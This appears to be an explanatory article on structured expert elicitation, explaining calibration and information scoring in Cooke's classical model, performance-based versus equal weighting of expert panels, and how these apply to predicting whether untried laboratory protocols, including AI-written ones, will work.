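# Structured Expert Elicitation and Calibration Weighting for Predicting Whether Untried Experiments Will Work

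## Asking experts whether an untried experiment will work

Structured expert elicitation is a formal, documented procedure for obtaining probability judgments from specialists and combining them. Engineers, regulators and scientists use it when a decision depends on a physical fact that nobody has measured, such as how toxic a new compound is to people or how likely a reactor core is to melt. It takes longer than asking one respected person for a best guess or informally asking colleagues. The formal procedure developed in nuclear safety. In 1975 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission documented how it had obtained probabilities from experts and opened the record to scientific review. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, count this as the first attempt to standardize the practice. The Commission found large differences between its experts, and researchers have worked since then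 on how to check and combine such judgments.

No data directly show how likely an untried experiment is to produce a given result, so someone has to estimate it, usually with data on related questions to draw on. For example, a toxicologist may know what a substance does to rats and have to judge what it would do to people. Colson and Cooke treat a case like this, measurable in theory but not in practice, as the ideal use of expert judgment. An expert panel is unnecessary for quantities that can be measured, such as the speed of light, or that have a long record and an agreed way of projecting it forward. A panel also doesn't help in a field without real expertise, and some outcomes depend so much on human behaviour that nobody may be able to predict them. Elicitation takes time, so it makes sense only where the answer could change a decision.

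People who evaluate AI systems face the same problem. An evaluator asks a model to write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory experiment, and wants to know whether a person who followed it would get the stated result. Reviewers can mark errors in the written protocol, but running it takes a laboratory, materials and trained staff, often for weeks, and a model can write protocols far faster than any laboratory can run them. The evaluator therefore often has a reviewer's opinion instead of a result, and needs to turn that opinion into a probability and know how far to trust it.

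### Probability as a degree of belief

A probability judgment is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something. "Probability" also commonly means relative frequency, which is how often something happens over many trials. *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise* (Christian, 2007), a survey of how engineers who work with soil and rock handle uncertainty, illustrates both meanings with an insurance policy. The company sets its price from the frequency of past losses, while the customer, who has one life and perhaps one house, buys according to a degree of belief.

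An untried experiment has no recorded success rate, so the probability that it will work has to be a degree of belief. Christian compares the ground under a building site to a shuffled deck of cards, whose order is fixed although no player knows it. Drilling another hole is like turning over another card. *Geotechnical Systems, Uncertainty, and Risk* (2023) discusses a remark by Georges Matheron, the founder of the statistics of ore deposits, that "probability is in the model, not in the ground". Much of what decides an experiment is also fixed but unknown. For example, a compound either dissolves in a given solvent at room temperature or it does not. Some of the uncertainty is closer to dice, since the same technician can follow the same steps and succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday. A usable question about an experiment therefore has to specify what counts as success, who is doing the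 work, and how many attempts they get.

Degrees of belief are personal but not arbitrary, because new evidence has to change them by a definite amount. In Christian's example, an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a site contains a layer of soil that would liquefy in an earthquake. A boring has a 30% chance of finding the layer if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it does not. If the boring seems to find the layer, the engineer's probability should rise from 0.5 to 0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5), or about 0.86. If it finds nothing, the probability should fall only to 0.42, because the boring would usually miss the layer even if it were there.

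Experts can give a single probability for an event that either happens or does not, or quantiles for a measured quantity. A quantile is a value that the truth will fall below with a stated probability, and experts usually give the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks the truth is equally likely to lie above or below the 50% quantile, or median, and has a 90% chance of lying between the other two.

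Suppose a laboratory wants to make a protein in bacteria that have never produced it, and needs at least 10 milligrams per litre. An expert could give a single probability that the yield will reach 10 milligrams per litre. Or she could give her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the yield, say 1, 6 and 30 milligrams per litre. The threshold of 10 lies between her 50% and 95% quantiles, which implies a chance of success between 5% and 50%. To narrow that range, an analyst has to assume a shape for the distribution between the quantiles or ask her for more of them.

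### Calibration and informativeness

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If a person is well calibrated, events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and her 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time. A single result can hardly test this, because about 30% of the experiments that a well-calibrated reviewer gives a 70% chance will still fail.

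An expert's calibration can be tested over a series of questions. Colson and Cooke give the example of an expert who states 90% ranges for ten quantities. She should expect about one true value to fall outside its range. If each range really had a 90% chance of containing the true value, the probability of three or more misses would be 0.07, of four or more 0.01, and of five or more 0.002. The calibration score in Cooke's classical model is based on this idea, though it also uses the expert's medians.

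People often do badly on such tests. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment in which 66 people chose the more frequent of two causes of death and gave the odds that they had chosen correctly. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time instead of the expected 99%. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time. People also give ranges that are too narrow. Across many kinds of people and judgments, between 20% and 50% of true values fell outside ranges that were supposed to miss only 2%.

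Calibration alone does not make a judgment useful. Suppose a reviewer knows only that half of the protocols a laboratory tries succeed, so she gives every protocol a 50% chance. Over a hundred protocols her calibration is excellent, but her answers don't help the laboratory choose which ones to run. The same can happen with ranges. If someone estimates a series of proportions by answering "between 0.05 and 0.95" every time, and the true proportions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, nine in ten of them will fall inside the range.

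This person lacks informativeness, which is how tightly a judgment concentrates on a few possible values. Colson and Cooke give the example of estimating the share of a population that has been exposed to some hazard. A 90% range from 0.03 to 0.90 rules out very little, while a health department could plan around a range from 0.05 to 0.10. The narrow range is better only if the expert who gave it is also well calibrated. If the true share is 0.40, the narrow range is wrong, and a planner would have been safer with the wide one. Any scheme for scoring experts has to balance these two qualities, because a person can easily achieve either one by giving up the other.

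### The embankment north of Boston

In 1974 engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out to make an embankment collapse. The embankment had stood 40 feet high on 120 feet of clay since 1968, according to *Undrained Deformation Behavior of Partially Consolidated Boston Blue Clay*. The team planned to pile more fill on one stretch until the foundation gave way. Alongside an international workshop, seven acknowledged experts predicted how many feet of additional fill this would take. Each gave a best estimate, a range they judged 50% likely to contain the true figure, and a minimum and maximum. Hynes and Vanmarcke published the results in 1976, and Christian also describes them.

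The embankment failed under 18.7 feet of new fill. The experts' best estimates averaged 15.6 feet, which Christian calls a good prediction because stability depends on the total height. The average implied a total only about 5% below the actual height of nearly 59 feet. If the experts' 50% ranges had been sound, three or four of the seven should have contained 18.7 feet, but none did. Only three of the seven ranges from minimum to maximum contained it. In many cases the minimum-to-maximum range was no wider than the 50% range, which makes little sense if "maximum" is taken literally. Hynes and Vanmarcke concluded that the words "minimum" and "maximum" were "essentially meaningless unless related to relative likelihood or probability". This is one reason elicitors ask for quantiles instead of best and worst cases.

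Twenty-six audience members also submitted estimates, with far less time to prepare, and 16 of their 50% ranges contained the true figure. Wider ranges would produce this pattern, but Christian finds no clear reason for it.

Seven well-calibrated, independent 50% ranges would all miss with a probability of 1 in 128, but these seven were not independent. Every expert was judging the same clay, so one unexpected feature of the ground could have thrown them all off in the same direction. Seven misses on seven different embankments would be much stronger evidence of overconfidence. The audience's results make a shared surprise a somewhat weaker explanation, since the true figure was evidently within what a less prepared group thought plausible. Slovic and colleagues compare the case with published estimates of the electron's mass, whose error bars also missed the true value, so overly narrow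 ranges are not peculiar to soil engineers.

### Credentials and track records

The seven engineers had the reputations that committees look for in advisers, and judged by their best estimates alone, they deserved them. But knowing a subject well is a separate ability from judging how well one knows it, and a list of publications is mostly evidence of knowing the subject.

Slovic and colleagues describe another experiment in which professional knowledge helped only partly. Participants saw a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start, with branches such as battery, fuel system and ignition, and a last branch for all other problems. They estimated what share of failures each branch caused. Some saw a diagram without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches, so their share for "other" should have grown to include the missing causes. Ordinary people should have given it 47%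 but gave it 14%. Car mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average should have given it 44% but gave it 22%. A reviewer who checks a protocol line by line may similarly overlook ways to fail that nobody wrote down.

Roger Cooke, the mathematician who developed the classical model, argues in an article for the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations, status or awards, and that anyone who wants a good forecaster should look at her record. He says past errors cannot simply be added up, because a three-year error is modest for the age of a Boeing 737 but not for the age of one's youngest daughter. He instead uses the expert's own probabilities as the common scale and counts how often the true value falls inside her 90% ranges. Experts differ a good deal on this measure, and about three quarters of them fail the test he applies.

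Such records are rare. Colson and Cooke point out that analysts turn to experts when the truth is unavailable, so most judgments are never compared with a result, and panels ask the public to trust their members' credentials instead. They also distinguish whether an expert's stated numbers reflect her beliefs from whether those beliefs fit the world. Nobody can measure the first, since asking her is the only way to learn her beliefs. To test the second, an analyst needs questions with known answers.

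### Three ways to use a panel

A panel usually produces several different distributions, but the decision-maker needs one. There are three main ways to combine them.

Cooke's classical model tests experts on seed questions before weighting their answers to a target question. The target question is one whose answer isn't yet known, such as whether a protocol will work. Seed questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows their answers or soon will, but the experts don't have them to hand. They should require professional reasoning, so asking for the population of Venice would be a poor choice. The analyst scores each expert's quantiles on the seed questions for calibration and informativeness, and gives higher scorers more weight on the target question.

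Another answer is to weight every expert equally, which requires no seed questions or judgments about who is better. Analysts usually do this with an equal-weight linear pool, which averages the experts' probability distributions.

An example in Cooke's article shows how much equally weighted and performance-weighted pools can differ. At the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts on foodborne illness estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The plain average of their medians was 553. The equally weighted pool had a median of 286 and a 90% range from 1 to 4,769, while the performance-weighted pool had a median of 230 and a range from 60 to 350. Cooke chose the example to illustrate the method, and the question was one of the 14 seed questions that set the weights, so the result shows what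 weighting does but is weak evidence that it works on new questions.

The remaining option is to have the experts discuss the question and revise their judgments. In the Delphi method, the best-known version, experts give estimates and reasons, read each other's, and revise over several rounds, aiming for agreement. Discussion can spread information that only one expert has, but it can also spread the opinion of whoever is most senior or insistent, which is partly why Colson and Cooke favour mathematical pooling. If the experts still disagree after the last round, the analyst has to pool their revised judgments mathematically and decide again whether to weight the experts equally.

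## Test the experts and weight them by score: Cooke's classical model

Cooke and the analysts who use his classical model treat an expert's probabilities as scientific data, which need checking against reality before anyone bases a decision on them. The experts' scores on the seed questions provide that check. Outsiders can use the scores to judge how good the panel is, and analysts use them to weight each expert's opinion.

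Colson and Cooke trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Cooke, Mendel and Thijs. Cooke developed the theory in full in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. He called the model "classical" because its scoring resembles classical hypothesis testing. Much of the early work concerned nuclear accidents. In the 1990s the European Commission and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran joint panels on how radioactive material would spread through the air, settle on the ground and enter food. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviewed 17 years of applications of the model. Later studies ranged from Asian carp in Lake Erie to the volcanic hazard around Vesuvius. In 2017 the U.S. National Academies recommended the approach for work on the social cost of carbon, the damage done by an extra tonne of emissions.

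The experts and the analyst agree on the scoring rules before anyone knows who will score well, and then accept the combined answer. Cooke calls this rational consensus. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) lists the four principles he thinks any such method must satisfy. Outsiders must be able to inspect the data and repeat the calculations (accountability). The method must compare the judgments with known facts (empirical control) and encourage experts to state what they really believe (neutrality). Nobody may judge the experts before seeing their answers (fairness). Cooke argues that anyone who accepts these principles but rejects the classical model has to name a further principle that it breaks, and Hanea and Nane know of nobody who has. Critics have instead questioned whether the model's scoring satisfies neutrality.

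### Counting where the true values fall

Hanea and Nane recommend that one or two specialists from outside the panel try the questions before the elicitation and point out ambiguous wording. The experts read a briefing document, practise giving quantiles and then answer on their own. Analysts originally met each expert individually in person, and now also use workshops and video calls.

*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (Barons and Aspinall, 2019) used seed questions about past changes in food prices and target questions about future changes under different Brexit scenarios. Ten experts sent Aspinall their answers confidentially so that they would not be influenced by each other's figures. For each price they gave a lowest plausible, a highest plausible and a best estimate. The scoring treats these as 5%, 95% and 50% quantiles, so the experts have to understand the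 words in that sense, which the engineers at the Boston embankment did not.

Three quantiles divide the possible values into four bins. Over many seed questions, about 5% of the true values should fall in a well-calibrated expert's lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% in the highest.

Suppose experts A and B each answer ten seed questions. One true value falls below A's 5% quantile, four fall in her second bin, five in her third and none above her 95% quantile. B's counts for the same four bins are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true values fall outside B's 5%–95% ranges, when only about one should.

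To turn these counts into a score, the analyst first measures how far the observed proportions, s, are from the stated ones, p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The measure is called relative information:

I(s; p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

The sum is zero when the proportions match exactly and grows as they differ more. An empty bin adds nothing. For A the sum is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45), or about 0.075. For B it is about 0.75.

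The analyst then multiplies by 2N, where N is the number of seed questions, which gives about 1.5 for A and 15 for B. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, this quantity follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom when N is large. Statisticians use that distribution to judge whether counts differ from expectation by more than chance would explain. If F(x) is the share of the distribution below x, then

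calibration score = 1 − F(2N × I(s; p))

A scores about 0.68 and B about 0.002. A perfectly calibrated expert would get a record at least as far off as A's in about 68% of panels, and one at least as far off as B's in about 0.2%. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, stresses that analysts use this p-value to measure how strongly the record supports an expert's stated probabilities, not to reject experts.

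The score depends only on which bin each true value falls in. A range that misses the true value by 1% counts the same as one that misses by a factor of a thousand, and a median close to the truth earns nothing extra. The classical model ignores the size of errors because, as Cooke argues, errors on different kinds of question cannot simply be added up.

With ten seeds, the best possible counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1, which give a score of 0.83. An expert needs at least 20 seeds to be able to score 1. Hanea and Nane also show how much chance can move the score. They imagine two experts who give identical 5% and 95% quantiles on ten seeds but different medians on four of them. On those four, the first expert's median equals the true value. By convention, a true value equal to the median belongs in the lower bin, so her counts become 1, 6, 2 and 1 and she scores 0.39, while the second expert scores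 0.83. Hanea and Nane conclude that any score above about 0.05 can count as good calibration and that analysts should not read much into differences between good scores.

### Measuring how concentrated the answers are

An expert who gives very wide ranges can still get a respectable calibration score. If all ten true values fall within her ranges, five below her medians and five above, her counts are 0, 5, 5 and 0 and she scores 0.55. The model's information score is higher for an expert whose ranges are equally reliable but narrower.

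To calculate it, the analyst needs a complete distribution for each answer, and three quantiles don't provide one. The classical model fills in the rest by spreading the probability evenly within each bin, which adds as little as possible to what the expert said. The outer bins need end points, so the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, if known, and usually extends it by 10% of its length on each side.

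Suppose two experts estimate a protein yield, one with quantiles of 1, 6 and 30 milligrams per litre and the other with 2, 15 and 50. Their answers run from 1 to 50, and extending that interval by 10% of its width at each end gives a range from −3.9 to 54.9. A yield cannot be negative, so the analyst has to cut the range off at zero by hand. For a percentage, the analyst can set the range at 0 to 100. Hanea and Nane advise doing the calculation on a logarithmic scale if the experts' answers span more than about four orders of magnitude.

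The information score compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over the same range. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the range that her four bins occupy, then

information = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

Suppose A and B estimate a percentage. A gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of 2, 20 and 70, so her bins occupy 2%, 18%, 50% and 30% of the range, and her information score is about 0.32. B gives 10, 40 and 60 and scores about 0.41. B's 90% range covers 50 percentage points, compared with 68 for A. The analyst repeats this for every seed question and averages each expert's scores.

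An expert who gives a wide range can still get a high information score if she concentrates her probability in a small part of it. In an example from Hanea and Nane, 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, slightly more than the 1.14 for quantiles of 40, 50 and 60, although the first range is three times as wide. The first expert scores higher because she puts 45% of her probability between 15 and 17. Information scores also depend on the rest of the panel. If one expert gives an extremely high 95% quantile, the range used to score the whole panel widens and everyone else looks more concentrated. Analysts therefore can't compare information scores from different studies.

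### From scores to weights

An expert's combined score is her calibration score multiplied by her information score, and her weight is her combined score divided by the sum of the panel's combined scores. This example assumes that the information scores above are A's and B's averages over all ten seeds.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each bin | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
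| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Combined score | 0.22 | 0.0007 |
| Weight without a cut-off | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Weight with a 5% cut-off | 100% | 0 |

If the two had been equally well calibrated, B's tighter ranges would have given him 56% of the weight, but his worse calibration leaves him with almost none. To match A's combined score, he would need an information score of about 120. Hanea and Nane found no score above 3.81 among 322 experts in studies before 2006.

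Calibration dominates because the calibration score is much more sensitive to changes in the answers than the information score. Information is a logarithm, so halving the distance between an expert's 5% and 95% quantiles adds only about 0.6 to it. The calibration score falls almost exponentially as the bin counts move away from what the expert stated. If two of B's six misses, one from each side, had fallen inside his ranges, his counts would be 2, 3, 3 and 2. His calibration score would rise from 0.002 to 0.10 and his weight to about 16%. Colson and Cooke report that information scores usually differ by a factor of about three within a panel, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. Cooke intends this, so that an expert can't make up for poor calibration with very narrow ranges.

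The same sensitivity means that differences in weight among good experts are partly luck. With many seeds, a perfectly calibrated expert is equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1. If two such experts' scores were independent, one would score at least five times as high as the other in one panel out of five, and would get correspondingly more weight if they were equally informative. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that the weights depend on the numerical values of the scores as well as their order. Small differences in score therefore affect the weights, although Hanea and Nane advise ignoring them. The harm is limited, because shifting weight between two good experts matters much less than giving it to a bad one.

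The analyst then uses the weights to combine the experts' answers to the target question. Suppose the question is what percentage of a batch of cells will survive freezing by a new method, and the experiment succeeds if at least 30% do. If A answers 2, 20 and 70 again, her distribution gives success a 41% chance. If B answers 10, 40 and 60, his gives it 65%. An equally weighted pool gives 53%, and the performance-weighted pool gives 41%, the same as A's distribution, because A has all the weight.

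This example works because survival is a quantity on a continuous scale. Cooke's 1991 book also describes a version for events that either happen or do not, but it needs many more seeds and analysts have rarely used it. Excalibur, the standard software for the classical model, doesn't include it. So an analyst who wants to know whether an experiment will work usually has to ask experts to predict a measured result.

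### The cut-off

The model also sets a minimum calibration score, below which an expert gets no weight. Cooke's theory requires a cut-off above zero but doesn't specify its value. In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke recalls that the statistician Simon French suggested choosing the value that gives the pool the highest combined score.

The analyst does this by trying each expert's calibration score as the cut-off. The lowest score keeps the whole panel, the next lowest drops the worst-calibrated expert, and the highest leaves only the best-calibrated one. For each cut-off, the analyst works out the pool's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles on the seed questions and scores the pool as if it were another expert. The analyst then uses the cut-off with the highest combined score for the target questions. Because the same seed questions both set the weights and judge them, a good score for the pool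 is weaker evidence than a good score on new questions.

Cooke rejects having a computer search for the weights that maximize the pool's score, because on real data such weights generally bear little relation to how well each expert did. An excellent expert could get zero weight because someone else's errors happened to cancel out better. Experts would also have a reason to tilt their answers towards the result they wanted.

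The optimized cut-off often removes experts with good scores, which can upset a panel. Hanea and Nane answer that "weight zero does not mean value zero", since other experts have usually contributed the same knowledge. The quantiles of an expert with zero weight also help set the range for everyone's distribution. In a study of ice sheets, leaving out one expert entirely made the pool's calibration worse. But this defence applies better to an expert whose good answers duplicate a colleague's than to B, who gets no weight because he was badly overconfident.

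Aspinall usually sets the cut-off low enough that every expert keeps some weight. Cooke thinks this departs from the reasoning behind scoring rules, although he accepts that Aspinall's results have been good.

The weights described so far are global, so each expert has the same weight on every question. Analysts can also use item-specific weights, which multiply an expert's calibration score by her information score on that question. An expert who knows little about one question can give a wide range there, which lowers her weight on it. This only helps if experts recognize which questions they know less about, and Cooke cites anecdotal evidence that they get better at this with training. Hanea and Nane found that item-specific weights gave the pool a higher combined score in 41% of 74 studies.

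### Does the score reward honest answers?

A scoring rule is proper if an expert gets her best expected score by stating what she actually believes, and strictly proper if any other answer gives her a worse one (Gneiting and Raftery 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Paying experts in proportion to the probability they gave to whatever happened is not proper, because an expert who thinks an experiment has a 70% chance of working does best by saying 100%. The Brier score instead penalizes her by the squared difference between her probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so her best answer is 70%.

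Critics object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asks whether the weights encourage experts to report their beliefs honestly for each variable. If an expert can gain influence by giving answers she doesn't believe, the model violates neutrality, which Cooke himself says every method must satisfy.

Cooke's reply is that the score is proper in the long run. Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges that she privately thinks will miss 30% of the time. If she is right, the observed proportions settle near those she believes as the number of seeds grows. I(s; p) then settles above zero, so 2N·I(s; p) grows without limit. Her calibration score eventually falls below any fixed cut-off, and she loses all her weight. An expert who states ranges she believes can expect an average calibration score of about one half for any number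 of seeds. The dishonest expert's narrower ranges can't make up for her lost calibration as long as information scores have an upper limit. Cooke proves this for independent seeds, a cut-off above zero and information scores that stay between two positive bounds.

Real studies use far fewer seeds than this argument needs. If exactly 30% of true values fell outside the expert's ranges, split evenly between the two sides, her calibration score would be 0.38 with ten seeds and would drop below 0.05 only with 26 or more. The 49 studies in Nane and Cooke's *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (2024) used 7 to 21 seeds each, most often ten. With so few seeds, an expert who narrows her ranges would probably lose some calibration but gain some information, and the theorem doesn't settle which effect is larger. The proof also assumes a fixed cut-off, but analysts choose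 it after seeing the answers. Cooke's independence condition may fail too, since an unexpected event can push many true values in the same direction. Calleo shows that this can make well-calibrated experts look badly calibrated.

Even with unlimited seeds, Cooke's result concerns an expert's average over all the questions, while Clemen's objection concerns each one. Suppose an expert answers 20 seed questions about percentages. On one she gives quantiles of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, and on another 99.997, 99.998 and 99.999, knowing that both answers are absurd. On the other 18 she gives honest medians but makes the ranges so wide that they can't miss. If half of those 18 true values fall above her medians and half below, her counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1 and her calibration score is a perfect 1, although none of her ranges was honest. Her information score doesn't reveal the problem either, because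 it ignores the true values and her two absurd answers have very narrow ranges. An analyst who read the answers would notice something this crude, but might miss a milder version. Clemen's objection therefore holds for individual questions, and Cooke's result addresses only a weaker version of it.

In defence, Nane and Cooke also argue that rewarding honesty and rewarding quality are different aims. Suppose an expert gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads. She would get the same total Brier score for 100 heads in a row as for 50 heads and 50 tails, because each toss scores the same either way. The score encourages her to be honest about each toss but doesn't show when the series as a whole fits her forecasts badly.

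Their other example compares two forecasters who each give the chance of rain for 1,000 days. Both use the same ten probabilities, from 5% to 95%, for 100 days apiece. The first is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5 of her 5% days, 15 of her 15% days and so on. For the second, it rains on 1 day in 100 at each probability below 50% and on 99 days in 100 at each probability above. The second forecaster's calibration is terrible, but her average Brier score is 0.18, which is lower (better) than the first's 0.34.

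Nane and Cooke take this as evidence that item-by-item scores are unsuitable for weighting experts, but that depends on how the forecasts will be used. A person who took an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain was above 50% would choose wrongly on 250 of the 1,000 days with the first forecaster and on only 10 with the second. Someone estimating how much rain to expect over a season's "45%" days would do much better with the first. The classical model suits this second kind of use, where a decision-maker puts the stated probability straight into a calculation. For choosing which of several experiments to run, an expert who can tell the good ones from the bad may be more useful, even if her stated probabilities are wrong.

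Using few seed questions also makes the chi-square approximation less accurate. Hanea and Nane simulated perfectly calibrated experts and found that the test statistic's distribution was quite far from chi-square with ten seeds and close to it with 100, more than any panel could answer in practice. Nane and Cooke accept that the approximation is poor with few seeds, but think it can still detect the large differences that are common between experts.

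They also propose a replacement score whose distribution for a well-calibrated expert is known exactly for any number of seeds. It depends only on how far each true value falls from the middle of the expert's distribution, so it can't detect consistent bias. If the true values always fell at an expert's 40% quantile, she would get the same score as if half fell there and half at her 60% quantile, although only in the first case does she always guess too high.

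## Give every expert the same weight

With only ten or so seed questions, luck strongly affects who scores well. Defenders of equal weighting conclude that the analyst should ignore these scores and give each member of an eight-person panel one eighth of the weight. They argue that even if some experts are better than others, an analyst can rarely tell who is better, and by how much, accurately enough for unequal weights to help. Equal weights also seem natural because someone has already checked the members' credentials when forming the panel.

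### The record of simple averages

In 1906 Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight and found that their average was very close to the true weight. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review more than fifty years of later research and conclude that simple averages are hard to beat. In a 1982 competition covering 1,001 time series, a simple average of forecasts outperformed the individual methods. In the later M4 competition, an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series. Economists who tried many weighting schemes for forecasting growth and unemployment found few that did better than the average.

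Clemen reviewed the early studies in 1989 and asked why the simple average was so robust. Economists now call this the forecast combination puzzle because, in theory, using each forecaster's past accuracy should improve on a simple average.

Most of this research concerns single-number forecasts, many of them from statistical models. Models fitted to the same data often make similar errors, so weighting them differently gains little. Experts on a panel may differ far more, so weighting could help more there. But economic forecasters usually have longer track records than the ten or so answers an elicitation provides, so good weights should be even harder to estimate for a panel.

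### What a noisy weight costs

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, explain the puzzle by the errors people make when they estimate weights from limited data. A small example shows how this works. Suppose A and B predict what percentage of cells will survive freezing, and neither consistently guesses too high or too low. A's errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and B's of 12. Their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they read the same literature. If A gets weight w and B gets the rest, the variance of the combined error is

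variance = 100w² + 144(1 − w)² + 120w(1 − w)

The best weight for A is 0.68, which gives a variance of 87, compared with 91 for equal weights. Even perfect knowledge of the experts' abilities would therefore reduce the standard deviation only from 9.5 points to 9.3.

The analyst has to estimate the weight from seed questions, which adds variance. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the amount as the variance of the weight multiplied by the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. The variance of that difference is 124 here. If the analyst picks the weight that would have worked best on ten seeds, and the errors follow a bell curve, the weight will typically miss 0.68 by about 0.30. This adds about 11 to the variance, nearly three times the reduction the best weight could achieve. Keeping the weight between 0 and 1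 lowers the added variance to about 8, which is still more than that reduction. The analyst would need about 25 seeds for the reduction to offset the added variance.

The equal weight is only 0.18 from the best weight. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes the general pattern, in which an estimated weight is often further from the true optimum than an equal weight.

The result changes if B is much worse than A. The table compares the example with one in which B's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points.

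| | B's errors: 12 points | B's errors: 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight for A | 68% | 100% |
| Variance with the best weight | 87 | 100 |
| Variance with equal weights | 91 | 175 |
| Variance with a weight estimated from ten seeds | 98 | 113 |

The case for equal weights is strong when experts are similarly skilled, but weak when some are much worse than others. The same trade-off applies to the classical model, even though it doesn't choose weights to minimize squared error.

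Wang and colleagues note that equal weights are exactly right when every expert has the same error variance and every pair has the same correlation. If each expert's errors have a standard deviation of 10 and every correlation is 0.5, the error variance of the average of n experts is 50 + 50/n. That is 60 for five experts and 55 for ten, and it stays above 50 however many experts are added. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that five to ten forecasters provide most of the benefit of averaging.

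Equally skilled experts don't always deserve equal weight. If two of three equally skilled experts trained in the same laboratory and tend to make the same mistakes, the third deserves more than a third of the weight. An analyst who scores each expert separately will not notice the shared mistakes. *Probability Forecasts and Their Combination* (Winkler, Grushka-Cockayne, Lichtendahl and colleagues, 2019) lists dependence between forecasters and poor calibration among the main challenges in combining forecasts.

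*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers a different explanation. In large samples, estimating the weights adds almost nothing to the noise in the usual comparison of accuracy. Most of the noise comes from the forecasts themselves, and it can hide large differences between weighting schemes. If so, a study that finds no advantage for unequal weights may have been unable to detect one.

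### Few questions, and one afternoon

Weights in real panels can be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, recalculated the experts' weights for all 560 ways of leaving out three seeds. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100% depending on which questions were left out. Cooke and his co-authors use this result to explain the limits of testing a method on part of the seeds, but it also supports the complaint that weights depend heavily on which questions the analyst chose.

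Good seed questions also take work. Cooke and colleagues say that finding them requires studying the subject in depth, preferably with a specialist on the analyst's team, and that analysts who understand the method well enough to explain it are even harder to find. They respond to the complaint about cost by arguing that most of the effort goes into wording the target questions clearly, which equal weighting also requires, and that clear target questions make seed questions easier to find.

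Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that unequal weights are unlikely to bring much benefit because analysts lack a reliable and valid measure of substantive expertise. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that their evaluation had not used extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments could settle the matter.

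Experts' scores might also differ by luck, for example because one expert is tired or the seed questions happen to suit her. Cooke and colleagues tested this on 49 panels. For each seed question, they randomly distributed the panel's answers among imaginary experts, so each had a mixture of real people's answers. They repeated this 1,000 times per panel. If the real experts differed only by chance, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 panels. It did so in 20.

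This is good evidence against luck that affects each answer separately, but weaker evidence against a bad day. An expert who was tired all afternoon would give a whole set of poor answers, and shuffling would break up that set just as it would for an expert with a lasting lack of skill. A low weight may still be right for target questions she answers in the same session, but it would be less justified if the analyst reused her score a year later.

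### Three things called "averaging"

Defenders of equal weights disagree about which calculation to use. An analyst can average the experts' best guesses, their quantiles or their whole distributions, and the results can differ greatly.

Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. If their best guesses (medians) are 0.5 and 10.5, the average is 5.5. Averaging the quantiles gives a 90% range from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and overlaps neither. Averaging the distributions, as the linear pool does, gives a 90% range from just above 0 to just below 11, with most of the probability near the two ends.

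The choice between averaging distributions and averaging quantiles matters if the numbers are protein yields and the experiment needs at least 8 milligrams per litre to succeed. One expert thinks it will almost certainly fail, and the other thinks it will almost certainly succeed. Averaging their distributions gives it about a 50% chance of success, which at least reflects the disagreement, while averaging their quantiles implies that it will almost certainly fail.

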